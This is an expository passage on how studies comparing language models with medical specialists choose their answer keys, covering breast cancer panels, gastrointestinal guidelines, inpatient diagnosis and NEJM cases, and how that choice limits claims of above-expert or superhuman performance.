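In recent studies that compare language models with medical specialists, the meaning of "above expert" depends on where the answer key comes from. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* used the verdicts of the St. Gallen 2025 expert panel on early breast cancer as its answer key, so no model could score above the panel. The models' first choices matched the panel's on 54% to 64% of questions, and one of their top two choices matched on 77% to 89% of the questions with more than two options. The questions were deliberately ambiguous, so a mismatch is weak evidence that the model was wrong.

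A written guideline can cause similar problems when it leaves a decision open. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, 23 of 90 answers conflicted with German guidelines, and 14 of those conflicts were major. Six of the 14 answers recommended further treatment that the guidelines made optional.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) made its answer key by having two senior specialists examine each case separately and then agree on a diagnosis. The specialists next reviewed the hospital ward's diagnosis and graded one from a randomly chosen model. A model could outperform the ward's doctors, but not the two specialists. They had settled on an answer before grading the model's, so a model that detected something they had missed could get credit only if they changed their minds. The researchers then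 used 330 of these panel evaluations to calibrate a jury of language models, so the jury may miss what the specialists missed.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes its results as "superhuman". It used difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose reports normally end with an established diagnosis, so a model could be right where every doctor was wrong. But the paper claims that models outperform individual physicians, and it notes that hospitals rely on generalists and specialists working together. A model could outperform individual physicians and still be less accurate than a panel's majority. These cases also have an established diagnosis, so they may have little in common with borderline lesions on which pathologists remain divided.
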